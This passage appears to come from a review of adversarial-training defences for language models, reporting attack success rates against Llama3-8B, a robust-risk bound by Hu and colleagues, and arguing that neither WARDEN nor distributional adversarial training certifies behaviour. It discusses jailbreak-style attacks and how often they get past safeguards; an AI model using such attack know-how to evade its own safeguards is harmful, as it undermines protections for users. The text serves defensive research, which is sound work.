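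Other experiments support the idea that coverage matters. Raising the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. When models were matched for how often they answered harmless prompts, training on the most effective prompts blocked the diffusion attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the least effective prompts. The continuous perturbations were also necessary. Without them, a different attack that tries many random variations of a prompt succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 0% against the full method.

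Hu and colleagues also prove that the robust risk on prompts from the diffusion model differs from the true robust risk by at most 2M times the average total variation distance between the generated and real prompts, where M bounds the loss. If that distance were 0.1 and M were 1, the difference would be at most 0.2. Nobody knows the distance for real language, and it could easily be large enough to make the bound useless. The theorem also assumes training uses the diffusion model's own distribution, but the method keeps only the most effective prompts.

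Neither WARDEN nor distributional adversarial training certifies a model's behaviour. Both papers report only the success of the attacks they tested. A certificate would need a precise set of allowed prompts and an upper bound on the harm that any of them could cause. Hu and colleagues limit the number of search steps but not the size of their perturbations, so their training does not define such a set. Even a proven bound for small changes to a prompt's vectors would not cover a translation or a complete rewording, which can change those vectors a lot.
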